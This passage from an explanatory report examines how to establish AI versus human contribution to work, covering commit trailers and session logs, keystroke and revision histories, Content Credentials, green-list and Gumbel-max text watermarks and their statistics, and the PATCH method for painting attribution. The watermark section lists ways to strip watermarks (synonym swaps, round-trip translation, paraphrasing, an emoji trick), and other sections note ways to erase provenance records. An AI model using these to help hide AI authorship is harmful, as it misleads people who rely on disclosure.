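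Anyone with permission to change the project can edit or delete its notes, and the Agent Trace format has no field for a signature. Git AI's home page, *Track AI Code all the way to production*, addresses accuracy by stating that agents report exactly which lines they wrote, but it gives no measured error rate.

The same page announces that Git AI is now part of OpenAI. Four Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* (2026), relaying a September headline from The New Stack, reports that OpenAI hired the founders to help demonstrate the return on investment of Codex, its coding agent. The extension is still open source, so outsiders can inspect how it counts lines. But OpenAI now sells one of the agents whose lines the extension counts, so an examiner should treat the extension's summary figures with the same care as Rubens's price list.

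### How often a record of AI coding exists

Most projects have no line-by-line record. More often, an examiner finds a trailer, a line such as "Co-authored-by: Claude" at the end of a commit message. Agents can add trailers automatically, and people can delete them.

In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million code repositories (stored projects with their histories). In data up to late 2025, they found 850,157 commits by Claude Code. Only 28,154 of these, or 3.3%, were under Claude's own account. Nearly all the others had a trailer or a similar signature in the message. The search of commit messages found only 843 commits by Codex, although a separate dataset called AIDev contained 814,522 Codex pull requests (proposed changes for a project's maintainers to review). Khosravani and Mockus explain that Codex's work usually enters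 a project through squash merges, which erase the agent's credit. The examiner should therefore save the pull requests as well as the code.

Even the combined search gives only a minimum, because some assistants leave almost no trace in commits. GitHub Copilot's settings files appeared in 92,276 projects, but its signature appeared in fewer than 0.5% of commits. The traces are fairly reliable where they exist. In samples the researchers checked by hand, every match to an agent's account was correct, as were 75% of the message signatures in the 2025 data and about 90% in the 2026 data. Searching by author name produced some false matches to people called Claude.

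A missing trailer may simply reflect a project's rules or the choice of AI tool. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) examined the instruction files that projects write for agents. Among files with rules for commit messages, 7.4% prohibited crediting the AI and 3.5% required it. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) studied commits, most of which mentioned AI somewhere, and found that the choice of tool was the best predictor of whether the message credited the AI explicitly.

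People sometimes disclose AI use outside commit trailers. *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (2026) found no AI co-author trailers in 23,065 commits by students on a prototyping course. Students who acknowledged AI did so in ordinary sentences, for example in the README file that introduces a project. Some projects ask for more detail. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) quotes one that requires contributors to choose between "fully AI-generated", "mostly AI-generated" and "mostly human-written". The first option also states that the contributor reviewed and validated the code, so it covers both who wrote the code and who checked it.

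Few contributors disclose their use of AI. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) reports that the median quantum-computing project disclosed AI use in 0.43% of its 2026 pull requests, compared with 4.56% for mainstream scientific projects. All eight mainstream projects asked for disclosure, but only three of the eleven quantum projects did, so the gap may reflect differences in the rules more than in AI use. In one project, a single maintainer made 1,107 of the 1,145 commits that disclosed AI. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) checked 200 pull requests that AIDev had not attributed to an agent and found signs of AI-written code or descriptions in 5.5% of them. The check could not detect contributors who used AI on their own computers and left no trace in the pull request.

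Full session logs record much more, but they also have gaps. Entire, an open-source logger, saves a developer's conversations with an agent and links them to commits. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 of these sessions from more than 700 public repositories. They could match the committed lines to the session unambiguously in only 47.7% of sessions, because one session can contribute to several commits and several sessions can contribute to one. They also examined 100 cases in which a person appeared to have deleted the agent's code. The code was gone in 92 cases, but it had reappeared with few changes in four and resembled the committed code in another four. A line-by-line record can therefore miss agent work that survives in another form, which happened in up to 8% of these cases.

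Logs may cover little of a project even when its developers have chosen to keep them. *Between the Commits* (2026) calculated that the first release of the SWE-chat data had a median of eight sessions per repository, and 17.6% of repositories had only one. If a developer abandons everything the agent produced, the session never reaches the repository. An examiner should compare a log's dates with those of the commits before assuming that it covers the whole job.

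Logging reduces privacy. In a public project, anyone can read the prompts and full transcripts that Entire stores in a separate branch of the repository. These may include a client's name or a developer's complaint about a colleague. Git AI keeps conversations out of the repository, on the developer's computer or in a separate store. That is safer for the developer, but the examiner then needs access to that location too, and the link in the note is useless if someone has deleted the conversation.

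### Documents and retyped text

Online word processors such as Google Docs keep a revision history, which shows earlier versions of a document and the account that made each change. If the consultant pastes in a 120-word paragraph from a chatbot, the history shows all 120 words appearing at once. That is a good reason to ask where they came from, though she may have pasted them from her own notes. If she retypes the chatbot's paragraph instead, the history shows her account adding 120 words over a few minutes, as it would if she had composed them.

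A keystroke log records every key, deletion and pause. People tend to pause and revise earlier sentences when they compose, and to type more steadily when they copy. A log of the retyped paragraph might therefore show unusually steady typing. That would suggest the text already existed, but it would be weak evidence of who wrote it, because someone typing up their own handwritten draft would produce a similar log. Someone who knows about the logging can also add pauses and false starts.

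Researchers have built editors that record the AI's side as well. For *CoAuthor* (2022), Lee, Liang and Yang had 63 people write stories and essays with suggestions from GPT-3, an early large language model, in 1,445 sessions. Their editor logged each keystroke, each suggestion and whether the writer accepted it. If a writer rejected a suggestion and then typed the same words, the log would contain both, and an examiner could match them. HaLLMark (Hoque and colleagues, 2024) keeps a writer's prompts and the model's replies alongside the document, so the log would still contain a reply that the writer retyped. If the words came from a chatbot outside the editor, neither log would contain the AI text to match them against.

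Once a writer turns on Grammarly Authorship, it tracks how text enters a document and produces a report that separates typed text from pasted and AI-generated text. The writer can share the report along with a replay of the writing. If the writer retypes AI text, the report correctly labels it as typed by a human, but a teacher could easily conclude that the writer also composed it.

The company that runs the editor creates these records. Writers usually can't alter individual entries, but they can get rid of the history by copying the finished text into a new document. A short history is weak evidence of misconduct, because people also move text between programs for ordinary reasons. If the examiner suspects that the writer retyped a chatbot's reply, the most useful extra record is the writer's chatbot history. A reply that matches the paragraph and predates it would be far stronger evidence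 than typing rhythm. But the writer can delete that history or use a secret account.

Keystroke logs are also intrusive. They preserve sentences the writer decided not to show anyone, reveal when the writer was working, and may show signs of a disability that affects typing. An examiner who only wants to know whether a paragraph was added all at once can ask for the revision history instead.

### Signed records of images

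The main standard for recording how someone made an image comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, whose members include Adobe and Microsoft. The standard's records, called Content Credentials, are signed statements attached to a file. Suppose the consultant uses an AI tool to remove a parked van from a photograph of a burst pipe for the report's cover. An editing program that supports the standard lists its actions, such as opening the photograph and replacing part of it, and computes a hash of the resulting image. It then uses a cryptographic key to sign the list and the hash together.

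A program that later reads the file recomputes the hash. If someone has changed the image without updating the credentials, the two hashes differ. If someone has changed the list, the signature no longer matches. When a second editing program changes the file, it can add its own signed statement and keep the first as part of the file's history. These checks protect the record much better than a git note, which anyone with access to the project can rewrite.

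Version 2.2 of the specification, from 2025, standardizes how programs describe AI's role. A program that creates an image has to state the type of source. One type means that a generative model produced the whole image. Another covers composites that include AI-generated parts, which would suit the photograph with the missing van. A program can also record which region changed and attach the prompt as an input, but the standard doesn't require either. One valid credential can therefore contain far more detail than another about who did what.

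Even with a valid signature, the credentials cannot show that the consultant thought of removing the van, or that she told the truth about work done in a program that doesn't support the standard. Someone could also photograph an AI image on a screen with a camera that signs its pictures. The credentials would correctly record a photograph, but a careless reader would think it showed a real scene.

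Content Credentials are also easy to lose. Screenshots don't preserve them, and many websites have removed such data from uploaded images. An image that has lost its credentials looks the same as one that never had them, so their absence is not evidence of AI use or of human work. The standard lets a signer add an invisible watermark or register a fingerprint of the image, which software can use to find a stored copy of the credentials. This works only if someone kept that copy and the watermark or fingerprint survived later editing. The examiner should ask for the original file rather than a copy from a website or a chat. Original files can contain details the examiner doesn't need, such as a photographer's name or location, so the maker may want to redact those entries before sharing the file.

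### What people make of a detailed editing record

In October 2026, Sahni, Dierk and colleagues tested in *Who Shaped What?* whether a fuller record would settle who had contributed what to an image. They built an image editor called Roop that links each part of a picture to the history of its edits, which they call spatial provenance. Roop's AI suggests changes to regions of a picture, and users can accept, reject or discuss them. Users can also paint over a region and describe a change of their own.

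Twenty people recruited at a large software company each edited two pictures for about 15 minutes. They chose all the changes to one picture themselves and had the AI carry them out, and they used Roop with its suggestions for the other. They rated their part in the creative decisions from 1 (the AI made all of them) to 7. The median rating was 5 when they chose the changes and 4 when the AI made suggestions. Fourteen people rated their part lower with suggestions, four rated it higher and two rated it the same. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). Participants also had different pictures and goals in the two tasks, so the suggestions may not explain all of the difference.

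The participants then marked which parts of the Roop picture were mainly their own decisions, mainly the AI's or shared, before seeing a heat map based on Roop's log. For each region, Roop added up the user's chat messages, the suggestions previewed and the requests for similar ones, then added a point if the user had rejected any suggestion and another if the user had applied any. A region with three messages, two previews and an applied suggestion would score 6. Roop then ranked the regions and coloured them from blue for the least activity to red for the most, so in a picture with only two scored regions, a score of 6 would be fully red and a score of 5 fully blue. Regions that users had painted themselves automatically got the maximum.

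Participants often disagreed with the map, even when they accepted that the log was correct. Eleven of the twenty distinguished between asking for a change and deciding how it would look. One had asked for zombies without having a particular kind in mind, and the AI chose the kind. Another agreed that the map showed "my actions very well", but considered the result shared because the AI had decided details such as the pattern on the clothes. Participants also didn't always count more activity as more contribution. One corrected a road repeatedly, gave up and accepted the AI's version, and then credited the road mainly to the AI. Another felt that repeated corrections had shaped the picture and counted them as creative work.

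The log helped participants remember things they had forgotten. After reading it, one participant changed an annotation to mark some buildings as more of a joint effort. Others recognised the extra actions in the log but kept their original judgment. The study cannot show whether the map or the participants were right, because it compared the map with participants' opinions, not an independent measure of contribution. The researchers had also described the map's colours in terms of human and AI creative effort, which may have encouraged participants to treat the map as a verdict and argue with it.

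Some of the disagreement came from the scoring formula, and a better formula might reduce it. But no formula that counts clicks can distinguish the person who gave up on the road from the person who kept improving the picture until it was right. An examiner with a log like Roop's should first get the maker's own account, as Sahni and colleagues did, so that the log can help the maker remember without supplying the answers. The examiner should then go through the log with the maker and ask what the maker had in mind for each region before the AI made its first suggestion.

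## Finding watermarks and measuring how much text carries them

If the consultant retypes a chatbot's paragraph, the revision history shows only that she typed it. Any watermark in the paragraph survives, because the signal is in the choice of words. To find it, the examiner needs either the secret key or help from someone who holds it, and enough text for the signal to stand out from chance.

### Green-list watermarks

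The green-list watermark is the simplest kind to test for. Before the model picks each token, the software uses the key and the preceding tokens to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It multiplies the probability of every green token by e^δ, where δ sets the strength of the watermark, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1.

In the earlier example, "Pipes laid in clay tend to", suppose the green tokens are "fail" (probability 0.30), "burst" (0.15) and some rarer tokens (0.05 in total), which add up to 0.50. If e^δ is 2, the total green weight doubles to 1.00 while the red weight stays at 0.50, so the software picks a green token two times out of three. The probability of "crack", which is red, falls from 0.40 to 0.27. Any of these words would look normal to a reader.

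A detector with the key rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. A person who writes without the key hits the green list only by chance, at a rate γ equal to the list's share of the vocabulary. For g green tokens out of n, the test statistic is

z = (g − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ))

Suppose a 200-token passage has 130 green tokens and half the vocabulary is green. An unwatermarked passage of that length would have about 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.1, so z is 30 / 7.1 = 4.2. Fewer than one unwatermarked passage in 50,000 would score that high. A 50-token passage with the same 65% of green tokens has a z of only 2.1, and about one unwatermarked passage in 60 would score at least that high.

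### Gumbel-max and SynthID-Text

A green list changes the model's probabilities, which can make the writing worse. The Gumbel-max watermark avoids this by changing only the source of the randomness. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson devised it at OpenAI in 2022. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, he recalls that a colleague built and tested it, but OpenAI's leaders decided not to use it, mainly because they feared losing customers to a rival without a watermark.

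For each candidate token w, the software uses the key and the few preceding tokens to compute a number U_w between 0 and 1 that looks random. It then picks the token with the smallest value of −ln(U_w) / P_w, where P_w is the model's probability for that token. With made-up values of U, and leaving out the rarer tokens, the example looks like this:

| Token | P | U | −ln(U) / P |
|---|---|---|---|
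| crack | 0.40 | 0.35 | 2.62 |
| fail | 0.30 | 0.52 | 2.18 |
| burst | 0.15 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| leak | 0.05 | 0.60 | 10.2 |

"Burst" is chosen here because its U is high. The U values differ in other contexts, and across many of them "burst" is chosen 15% of the time, the same as without a watermark.

The detector looks up the U of each token in the text, a value called Y here. It doesn't need the prompt or the model's probabilities. In text written without the key, Y is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it averages 0.5. Winning tokens tend to have a high U, so Y averages more in watermarked text. The average is 0.67 if the model was choosing between two equally likely tokens, and 0.91 if it was choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

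One way to test a passage for a watermark is to add up −ln(1 − Y) over its tokens. Without a watermark, each token contributes 1 on average, so 200 tokens give a total of about 200, with a standard deviation of about 14. With a watermark, if every token had been a choice between two equally likely candidates, the total would be about 300, or about seven standard deviations higher.

A drawback of Gumbel-max is that users who ask a model the same question twice may get the same answer, because with one key the same context always produces the same choice. OpenAI's textGrain, released in October 2026, keeps some of the randomness. Its first author, Xiang Li, explains it in an interview, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), using a model that is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half of the keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%. The average over all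 keys is still 50%, but each key leaves a preference that a detector can find.

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, chooses each token through a small tournament. The software might draw eight candidates from the model's probabilities, with repeats allowed, and pair them off. In each round, it uses the key and the preceding tokens to give every candidate a score of 0 or 1. The higher score wins, with ties settled at random, and the winner of the third round goes into the text. The detector averages the scores of the tokens in the text it is checking. The average is about one half for unwatermarked text and higher for watermarked text.

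### Code and other predictable text

All these schemes work only when the model has more than one possible next token. If one token has all the probability, all eight candidates in the tournament are the same. In Gumbel-max, that token wins whatever its U is, so its Y is as random as in a person's writing. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that names Isaac Newton's most famous work as *Principia*. The only correct next word is "Mathematica", so the watermark cannot affect the choice.

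For this reason, Anthropic expects code to carry less of a watermark than most prose, except where wording is free, as in comments. Aaronson thinks most code offers plenty of choice, since programmers can name variables as they like, vary the spacing, and write c = a + b or c = b + a. Many programmers run tools that standardise spacing, though, which would remove some of these choices. Both views are plausible, because the strength of the evidence depends on how many free choices the whole file contains. The consultant's 600 lines of code might contain enough even if the ten-line function for missing dates doesn't.

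### From detection to proportion

A positive test shows that some of the text carries a watermark. To find out how much, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts*, treat a document as a mixture. If ε is the share of tokens whose signal is intact, each token's detection score follows the distribution

(1 − ε)μ₀ + εμ₁

Here μ₀ is the distribution of scores for text without a watermark, which the examiner knows. The distribution for watermarked text, μ₁, depends on the model's probabilities at each point, and so on the prompt, which the examiner has usually not seen.

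With a green list this causes a problem that no amount of text can solve. Each token is simply green or red. Let m be the average chance that a watermarked token is green, and suppose again that half the vocabulary is green. The expected share of green tokens is then 0.5(1 − ε) + mε. If a very long document is 60% green, ε(m − 0.5) must equal 0.10, and many pairs of values satisfy that:

| Share of tokens with the signal (ε) | Chance that such a token is green (m) |
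|---|---|
| 100% | 60% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 25% | 90% |
| 20% | 100% |

The document could be entirely AI text with a weak signal or half AI text with a stronger one. The count still rules out any share below 20%, because m cannot exceed 100%. An examiner who knew m could work out ε, but m varies with the subject and the prompt. Li and colleagues also show that a standard method of estimating both numbers together gives a wrong answer even with unlimited data.

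Gumbel-max avoids the problem because Y can take any value between 0 and 1, and very low values suggest unwatermarked text. One unwatermarked token in ten has a Y below 0.1. For a watermarked token chosen from two equal candidates, the chance is 0.1², or one in a hundred. If half the tokens are watermarked, about 5.5% of all tokens will have a Y below 0.1. The simplest estimate by Li and colleagues divides that share by the 10% expected without a watermark and subtracts the result from 1, which gives 1 − 0.055/0.10 = 45%, compared with the true share of 50%. Lowering the cut-off to 0.01 brings the estimate to 49.5%, since watermarked tokens almost never have a Y that low.

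The lower cut-off is more accurate on average but leaves very few tokens to count. Even with a cut-off of 0.1, chance would typically move the estimate for a 500-token passage by about ten percentage points. Li and colleagues therefore developed a better estimator that uses every value of Y. It takes the typical pattern of watermarked scores from a similar open model that the examiner can run.

The researchers tested the estimation method on text from three open models, mixing watermarked and unwatermarked tokens in known proportions. With the Gumbel-max watermark and normal sampling randomness, the average error was between 0.4 and 1.7 percentage points. It rose to between 2.6 and 7.5 points when the models sampled less randomly. Keeping errors within the lower range requires far more text than one short report, and the examiner also needs an open model that behaves like the one that generated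 the text.

The proof that ε can be recovered covers Gumbel-max and one other scheme with continuous scores, but not SynthID-Text, whose scores are whole numbers. This matters in practice because Google and Anthropic both use versions of SynthID-Text.

### Finding the watermarked passages

The water company would care more about where the watermark is than about how much of the report carries it. Change-point methods search for places where the typical detection score shifts. Suppose the score Y averages 0.50 over the first 120 tokens of a 300-token section and 0.67 over the rest. The program tries every possible split, compares the scores on each side, and finds that the difference is largest when it splits after token 120. It then searches for further splits within each part.

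The largest of 299 differences would look large even in text with no watermark. The program can allow for this by shuffling the scores many times and recording the largest difference each time. If the largest difference in the original order is bigger than almost all of those, the boundary is probably real. Its position is still approximate, because moving it by a few tokens hardly changes either average.

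Finding where a watermark appears in a text is harder than measuring how much of the text carries it. Li and colleagues tried a method that labels each token as watermarked or not, then used its labels to calculate the overall share. On Gumbel-max text, its average errors were between 8 and 28 percentage points, much larger than those of their own estimator. They left out a change-point method because it was slow and inaccurate.

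An examiner will overstate the evidence if she scans a whole report, picks the passage with the most suspicious scores and then tests it as if she had chosen it in advance. Some passage always has the highest score, even when a person wrote the whole report.

### Bounds for passages chosen after looking

*Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for calculating a minimum number of watermarked tokens in any passage an examiner selects. The minimum remains valid even if she selects the passage after seeing the scores.

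The method first turns each Y into a sign and a size. The sign is plus if Y is above 0.5 and minus if it is below, and the size reflects how far Y is from 0.5. For an unwatermarked token, plus and minus are equally likely whatever the size, while watermarked tokens tend to be plus.

Next, the program gives more weight to tokens in stretches where many sizes look like those of watermarked text. It sets these weights using only the sizes, so the signs of unwatermarked tokens are still like fair coin flips. If its assumptions about how watermarked tokens cluster are wrong, the method may find less of the signal, but it won't produce false certainty.

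The program can now test whether any given set of tokens could be entirely unwatermarked. It ranks the tokens by weighted size. Then, for every k, it subtracts the number of minus signs among the top k tokens from the number of plus signs, divides by √k, and keeps the largest result. For example, if 40 of the top 50 tokens are plus and 10 are minus, the result for k = 50 is 30/√50, or about 4.2, well above what coin flips usually give. The set fails the test if its largest result is too high to be explained by chance.

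To assess a passage, the method finds the largest set of its tokens that passes the test. If the largest such set in a 100-token passage has 80 tokens, at least 20 tokens must carry the signal, and He and colleagues call those 20 certified. Checking every set would take impossibly long, but they prove that a much faster calculation gives the same answer.

The guarantee comes from the set of all tokens in the document that truly lack the signal. This set has at least a 95% chance of passing the test. If it passes, it is among the sets considered for every passage, so no certified count can be higher than the true one. The 5% risk of error therefore covers all possible passages together, and the examiner can compare as many as she likes without increasing it.

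He and colleagues tried the method on a document whose history they knew. They built a review of how a company should recover from a database failure, using excerpts from GitLab's public report on its 2017 outage. Using a Gumbel-max watermark, the open model Qwen3.5-9B drafted three analyses, on maintenance, backups and recovery drills. The same model, without the watermark, then revised the wording to imitate human editing, changing at most 3% of the tokens. The finished review had 5,454 tokens, 2,095 of them in the AI-drafted sections. After setting aside tokens that followed a repeated four-token sequence, the researchers knew that 2,008 still carried a usable signal.

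| Text examined | Tokens | Certified tokens | Minimum share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole review | 5,454 | 869 | 15.9% |
| Best 128-token window | 128 | 2 | 1.6% |
| Best 256-token window | 256 | 12 | 4.7% |
| Best 512-token window | 512 | 61 | 11.9% |
| Three selected passages together | 1,868 | 674 | 36.1% |

For the whole review, the method certified less than half of the tokens that carried the signal. The bounds for short windows are much weaker. About 96% of the tokens in the AI-drafted sections had kept the signal, but the method certified only 1.6% of the tokens in the best 128-token window. The figure is low because a passage of about a hundred words provides little evidence when the guarantee must also cover every other passage, so it doesn't show that the window contains almost no AI text.

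The method certifies many more tokens when it assesses passages together. It certified 41, 23 and 209 tokens in the three selected passages when it assessed them separately, a total of 273, and 674 when it assessed them together. The signal was actually present in 97.5% of the passages' tokens. The method can also pick out individual tokens. With a target of at most 20% errors, it selected 560, all of which carried the signal.

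An examiner who already knows which passage matters, such as the clay finding in the consultant's report, should choose it before running any detector. She can then use an ordinary test, which is more likely to detect a watermark because it doesn't have to correct for all the passages she might have chosen. The method of He and colleagues is more useful when she doesn't yet know where to look.

One constructed review is limited evidence, particularly as a model did the editing. He and colleagues also simulated 1,024-token documents by inserting two 128-token watermarked passages into ordinary web text. The method detected a watermark in 96 of 100 documents and certified 68 tokens on average. It also worked in simulations with SynthID-Text, which makes it relevant to systems in use now. Its guarantee assumes that the scores of unwatermarked tokens are independent, and He and colleagues say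 that repeated text and some kinds of editing may break that assumption.

### Editing and missing watermarks

Editing a watermarked text spoils the evidence from more tokens than it changes, because the detector reconstructs the random numbers for each token from the tokens before it. If a scheme uses four preceding tokens, as in the database review, one change can affect five scores: the changed token's and those of the next four. Replacing a random 10% of tokens would leave about 59% of the scores intact (0.9⁵), and replacing 25% would leave about 24%.

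OpenAI's tests of textGrain show that replacing words with synonyms can make a watermark much harder to detect. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports the results for a detector set to flag 1% of unwatermarked passages by mistake. On psychology texts, it found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages. The rates for mathematics were substantially lower. Rijo also reports that in an editing test with 400-token passages, the detection rate fell from 92% to 66% when the testers replaced 10% of the words with synonyms, and to 17% when they replaced 25%.

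People who want to remove a watermark have easier methods than replacing words by hand. Aaronson mentions translating the text into French and back, or having an open model paraphrase it. Someone can also ask a chatbot to put an emoji after every word, then delete the emojis, which changes the tokens that precede each word. Text from an open model run on a private computer may have no watermark to remove.

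A negative result is therefore poor evidence that a person wrote the text. A detector also misses watermarks made with a different key, so Anthropic's detector cannot recognise text from another company's model even if that company also uses SynthID-Text.

A positive result is better evidence, but false positives still matter when the examiner checks many documents. Schnell's example has 10,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI. If all 100 carried a textGrain watermark and the detector caught 95% of them, a 1% false positive rate would mean that it also flagged 99 innocent students. The examiner can use a stricter threshold for long texts, where a watermark gives a much stronger signal. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December 2026, reports that a new Gumbel-max system detects 91% to 95% of watermarked text with a false positive rate of 0.1%. At that rate, the detector would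 flag about ten innocent students.

Even a correctly detected watermark is evidence only about who chose the words. If Claude translates a report that the consultant wrote in Spanish, the translation carries a watermark because Claude chose every English word, even though all the findings are hers. A passage she writes in her own words has no watermark, even if it describes the agent's discovery that pipes in clay burst most often.

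Text that blends human and AI writing throughout is difficult for the same reason. Anthropic says its watermark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. Light proofreading usually adds too few new words for a detector to find the watermark, but Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that proofread text can still carry a mark.

Xiang Li, who worked on both the 2025 estimator and textGrain, told 樊 that a watermark is a lead for an investigation and cannot by itself show the human and AI shares of a text. This is consistent with the estimator, because ε measures the share of tokens that have kept the signal, which can be lower than the AI's share of the wording if someone has edited the AI's output.

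### Who uses watermarks and who can check them

By early December 2026, several large providers had introduced text watermarks, mainly to comply with EU law. The details in this table come from Anthropic, Rijo, Aaronson, and Information Age, an Australian technology magazine.

| Provider | Text | Images and audio | Who can check text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text in Gemini | SynthID in most AI images and audio | Google restricts access |
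| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text in supported Claude models, worldwide | Signed metadata in supported image files | Approved organisations |
| OpenAI | textGrain for eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU; optional for programmers worldwide | Invisible watermarks and signed metadata | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

Anthropic's list of supported models includes the current Claude models and many older ones. For some older models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, the watermark may be unreliable if a programmer changes the settings that control randomness. OpenAI announced on 5 October that it would introduce its watermark in the EU over the following weeks. Outside the EU, ordinary ChatGPT text doesn't carry a watermark by default, so whether there is one to find could depend on where the consultant worked.

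Images and audio are easier for outsiders to check than text. OpenAI has a public web tool for both, and Anthropic offers a free checker for the signed metadata in Claude's files. MagicShot's *SynthID AI Watermark Hits Google Search and Chrome at I/O 2026* (2026), a vendor's blog post, reports that Google has added SynthID to its search engine and browser and launched a detection service for business customers.

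Access to text detectors is much narrower. Anthropic accepts applications from regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, and from some companies that need to check their own Claude output. A university might qualify, but a water company checking a consultant's report probably wouldn't. OpenAI decides who gets access case by case, and has kept its text detector off the public web because of the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. The detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark, and doesn't identify the user or reveal the conversation.

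Google has released code for SynthID-Text that other developers can add to their own models, but they can't use it to check text from Gemini because they don't have Google's key. An examiner who doesn't know which model the consultant used would need access to several companies' detectors, and each additional test adds a chance of a false positive. If three independent detectors each had a 1% false positive rate, about 3% of unwatermarked texts would trigger at least one.

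## Testing whether one work shows more than one hand

Suppose the consultant's session log is gone, no detector finds a watermark, and the water company has nothing else that she wrote. The examiner then has no reliable sample of her writing or the agent's to compare with the report, but can still check whether parts of the report differ from each other more than one maker's work normally does. Physicists and art historians have developed such a method for paintings.

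### How PATCH compares parts of a painting

Van Horn, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *PATCH* (pairwise assignment training for classifying heterogeneity), describe a way to study workshop paintings when nobody has a sample of each assistant's work. The method trains a program to tell two regions of paint apart. If the program cannot learn to do so, the same person probably painted both regions in similar conditions.

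A scanner first measures the height of the paint surface, at points a tenth of a millimetre apart for the El Greco pictures discussed below. Software subtracts any broad warping of the canvas, leaving the fine relief made by the brush. The researchers choose regions by hand, each covering one kind of subject, such as a face or a robe. The program cuts the regions into patches one centimetre square, trims the corners and turns each patch at random, so that the comparison doesn't depend on the direction of the strokes.

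The program then takes two regions and trains a neural network on 70% of their patches, each labeled by region. The network sorts the other 30% by region. It trains for 25 rounds, and the program records its best score. The program repeats this process 26 times with a new random selection of patches each time.

With 180 patches from each region, the network has 108 to sort. Guessing would get 54 right on average, but the program keeps the best of 25 scores, and the best of 25 rounds of guessing is typically about 64 right, or 59%. A network that scores 59% has therefore done no better than guessing. If the 26 best scores look like the results of guessing, PATCH counts the two regions as the same.

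After comparing every pair of regions, PATCH links those it counted as the same, drops the least reliable 9% of links, and looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them. It measures how separate the groups are by their modularity, Q, which is the share of links that fall inside groups minus the share expected if the links were random. If every pair of regions is linked, Q is 0. Two equal groups with no links between them give a Q of 0.5, and nine such groups give 0.89.

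### The student paintings and the El Grecos

The researchers tested PATCH on 25 small paintings by nine student artists, who had all worked from the same photograph of lilies with the same types of brush, paint and canvas paper. According to a supplement to the preprint *PATCH* (2025), the method correctly identified 20 of the 23 pairs by the same artist and 275 of the 277 pairs by different artists. After it dropped the weakest links between paintings, it sorted them into nine groups, one for each student.

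That perfect grouping is weaker evidence than it sounds. The researchers had tuned the network on the same student paintings, and they chose to drop 9% of links because two of the 22 links among those paintings were wrong. A fair test of the whole procedure would need new paintings by known artists.

They then applied PATCH to two paintings by El Greco. Scholars generally accept *Christ on the Cross with Landscape*, in Cleveland, as entirely his own. He contracted to paint *The Baptism of Christ* for a Toledo hospital in 1608, but it was still in his workshop when he died in 1614, and the hospital received it about a decade later. Art historians have attributed most of the top half to El Greco, and John the Baptist and the figure in red beside him to El Greco's son, Jorge Manuel. They disagree about who painted the figure of Christ.

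| Works compared | Paintings or regions | Pairs | Pairs counted as the same | Groups | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student paintings | 25 | 300 | 22 (7%) | 9 | 0.875 |
| *Christ on the Cross* | 24 | 276 | 123 (45%) | 2 | 0.231 |
| *The Baptism of Christ* | 55 | 1,485 | 356 (24%) | 4 | 0.341 |

Network researchers often treat a Q of 0.3 or more as evidence of real groups. *Christ on the Cross* falls below that, which fits a single painter. But PATCH classified 55% of the pairs of regions in the painting as different. If El Greco painted all of it, a "different" result often has a cause other than a change of painter. Van Horn and colleagues suggest damage to the canvas or old restoration work.

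In the *Baptism*, one group covers much of the top, another covers John the Baptist and Christ's torso and hands, and a third covers Christ's face and many of the background angels. This roughly matches the traditional division between father and son, but nearly a third of all the links run between the groups. Van Horn and colleagues argue that three different painters would have produced more clearly separated groups, as the students did. The comparison with the students' 0.875 is a little unfair, since three separate groups of equal size can reach only 0.67, but the *Baptism* is far below that too.

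The fourth group covers Christ's legs and the rocks at the bottom, and has few links to the rest. Documents suggest this is because an unknown artist turned the landscape at the bottom into a river after the hospital received the picture, and somebody removed the river after 1908.

### What else could explain the *Baptism*

Van Horn and colleagues suggest that one artist may have used different brushes, or painted God and the angels differently from the earthly figures. El Greco may also have suffered strokes in the 1590s and in 1608 that affected his hand. Any of these could produce differences within one man's work.

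The main rival explanation is that several painters worked alike. In Scientific American's *Did AI just solve the mystery*, the physicist Richard Taylor says that students may vary more than artists who trained in the same workshop. This is a serious objection, because each student was free to choose a technique, while Jorge Manuel worked in his father's shop. The researchers doubt that shared brushes would be enough to make two painters' work look alike, since the students had matching brushes and PATCH could still distinguish their work. A test on a teacher and pupils who had learned to imitate the teacher would be more informative.

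Mark Hamilton, a visiting researcher at MIT, told the same magazine that he would be cautious about any result on old paintings until the researchers had tested PATCH on some whose makers art historians already know. The art historian José María Riello thinks it is too early for the technology to separate a master's hand from his collaborators', but that it can help historians form new questions. Smithsonian magazine's *Can A.I. Determine Which Artist Made a Painting?*, which quotes Riello, also states that PATCH attributed parts of the *Baptism* to El Greco. PATCH could not have done so, because nobody gave it a sample labelled as his. It linked parts that scholars had attributed to him with parts they had attributed to others. The same links could appear if Jorge Manuel had painted all of those parts.

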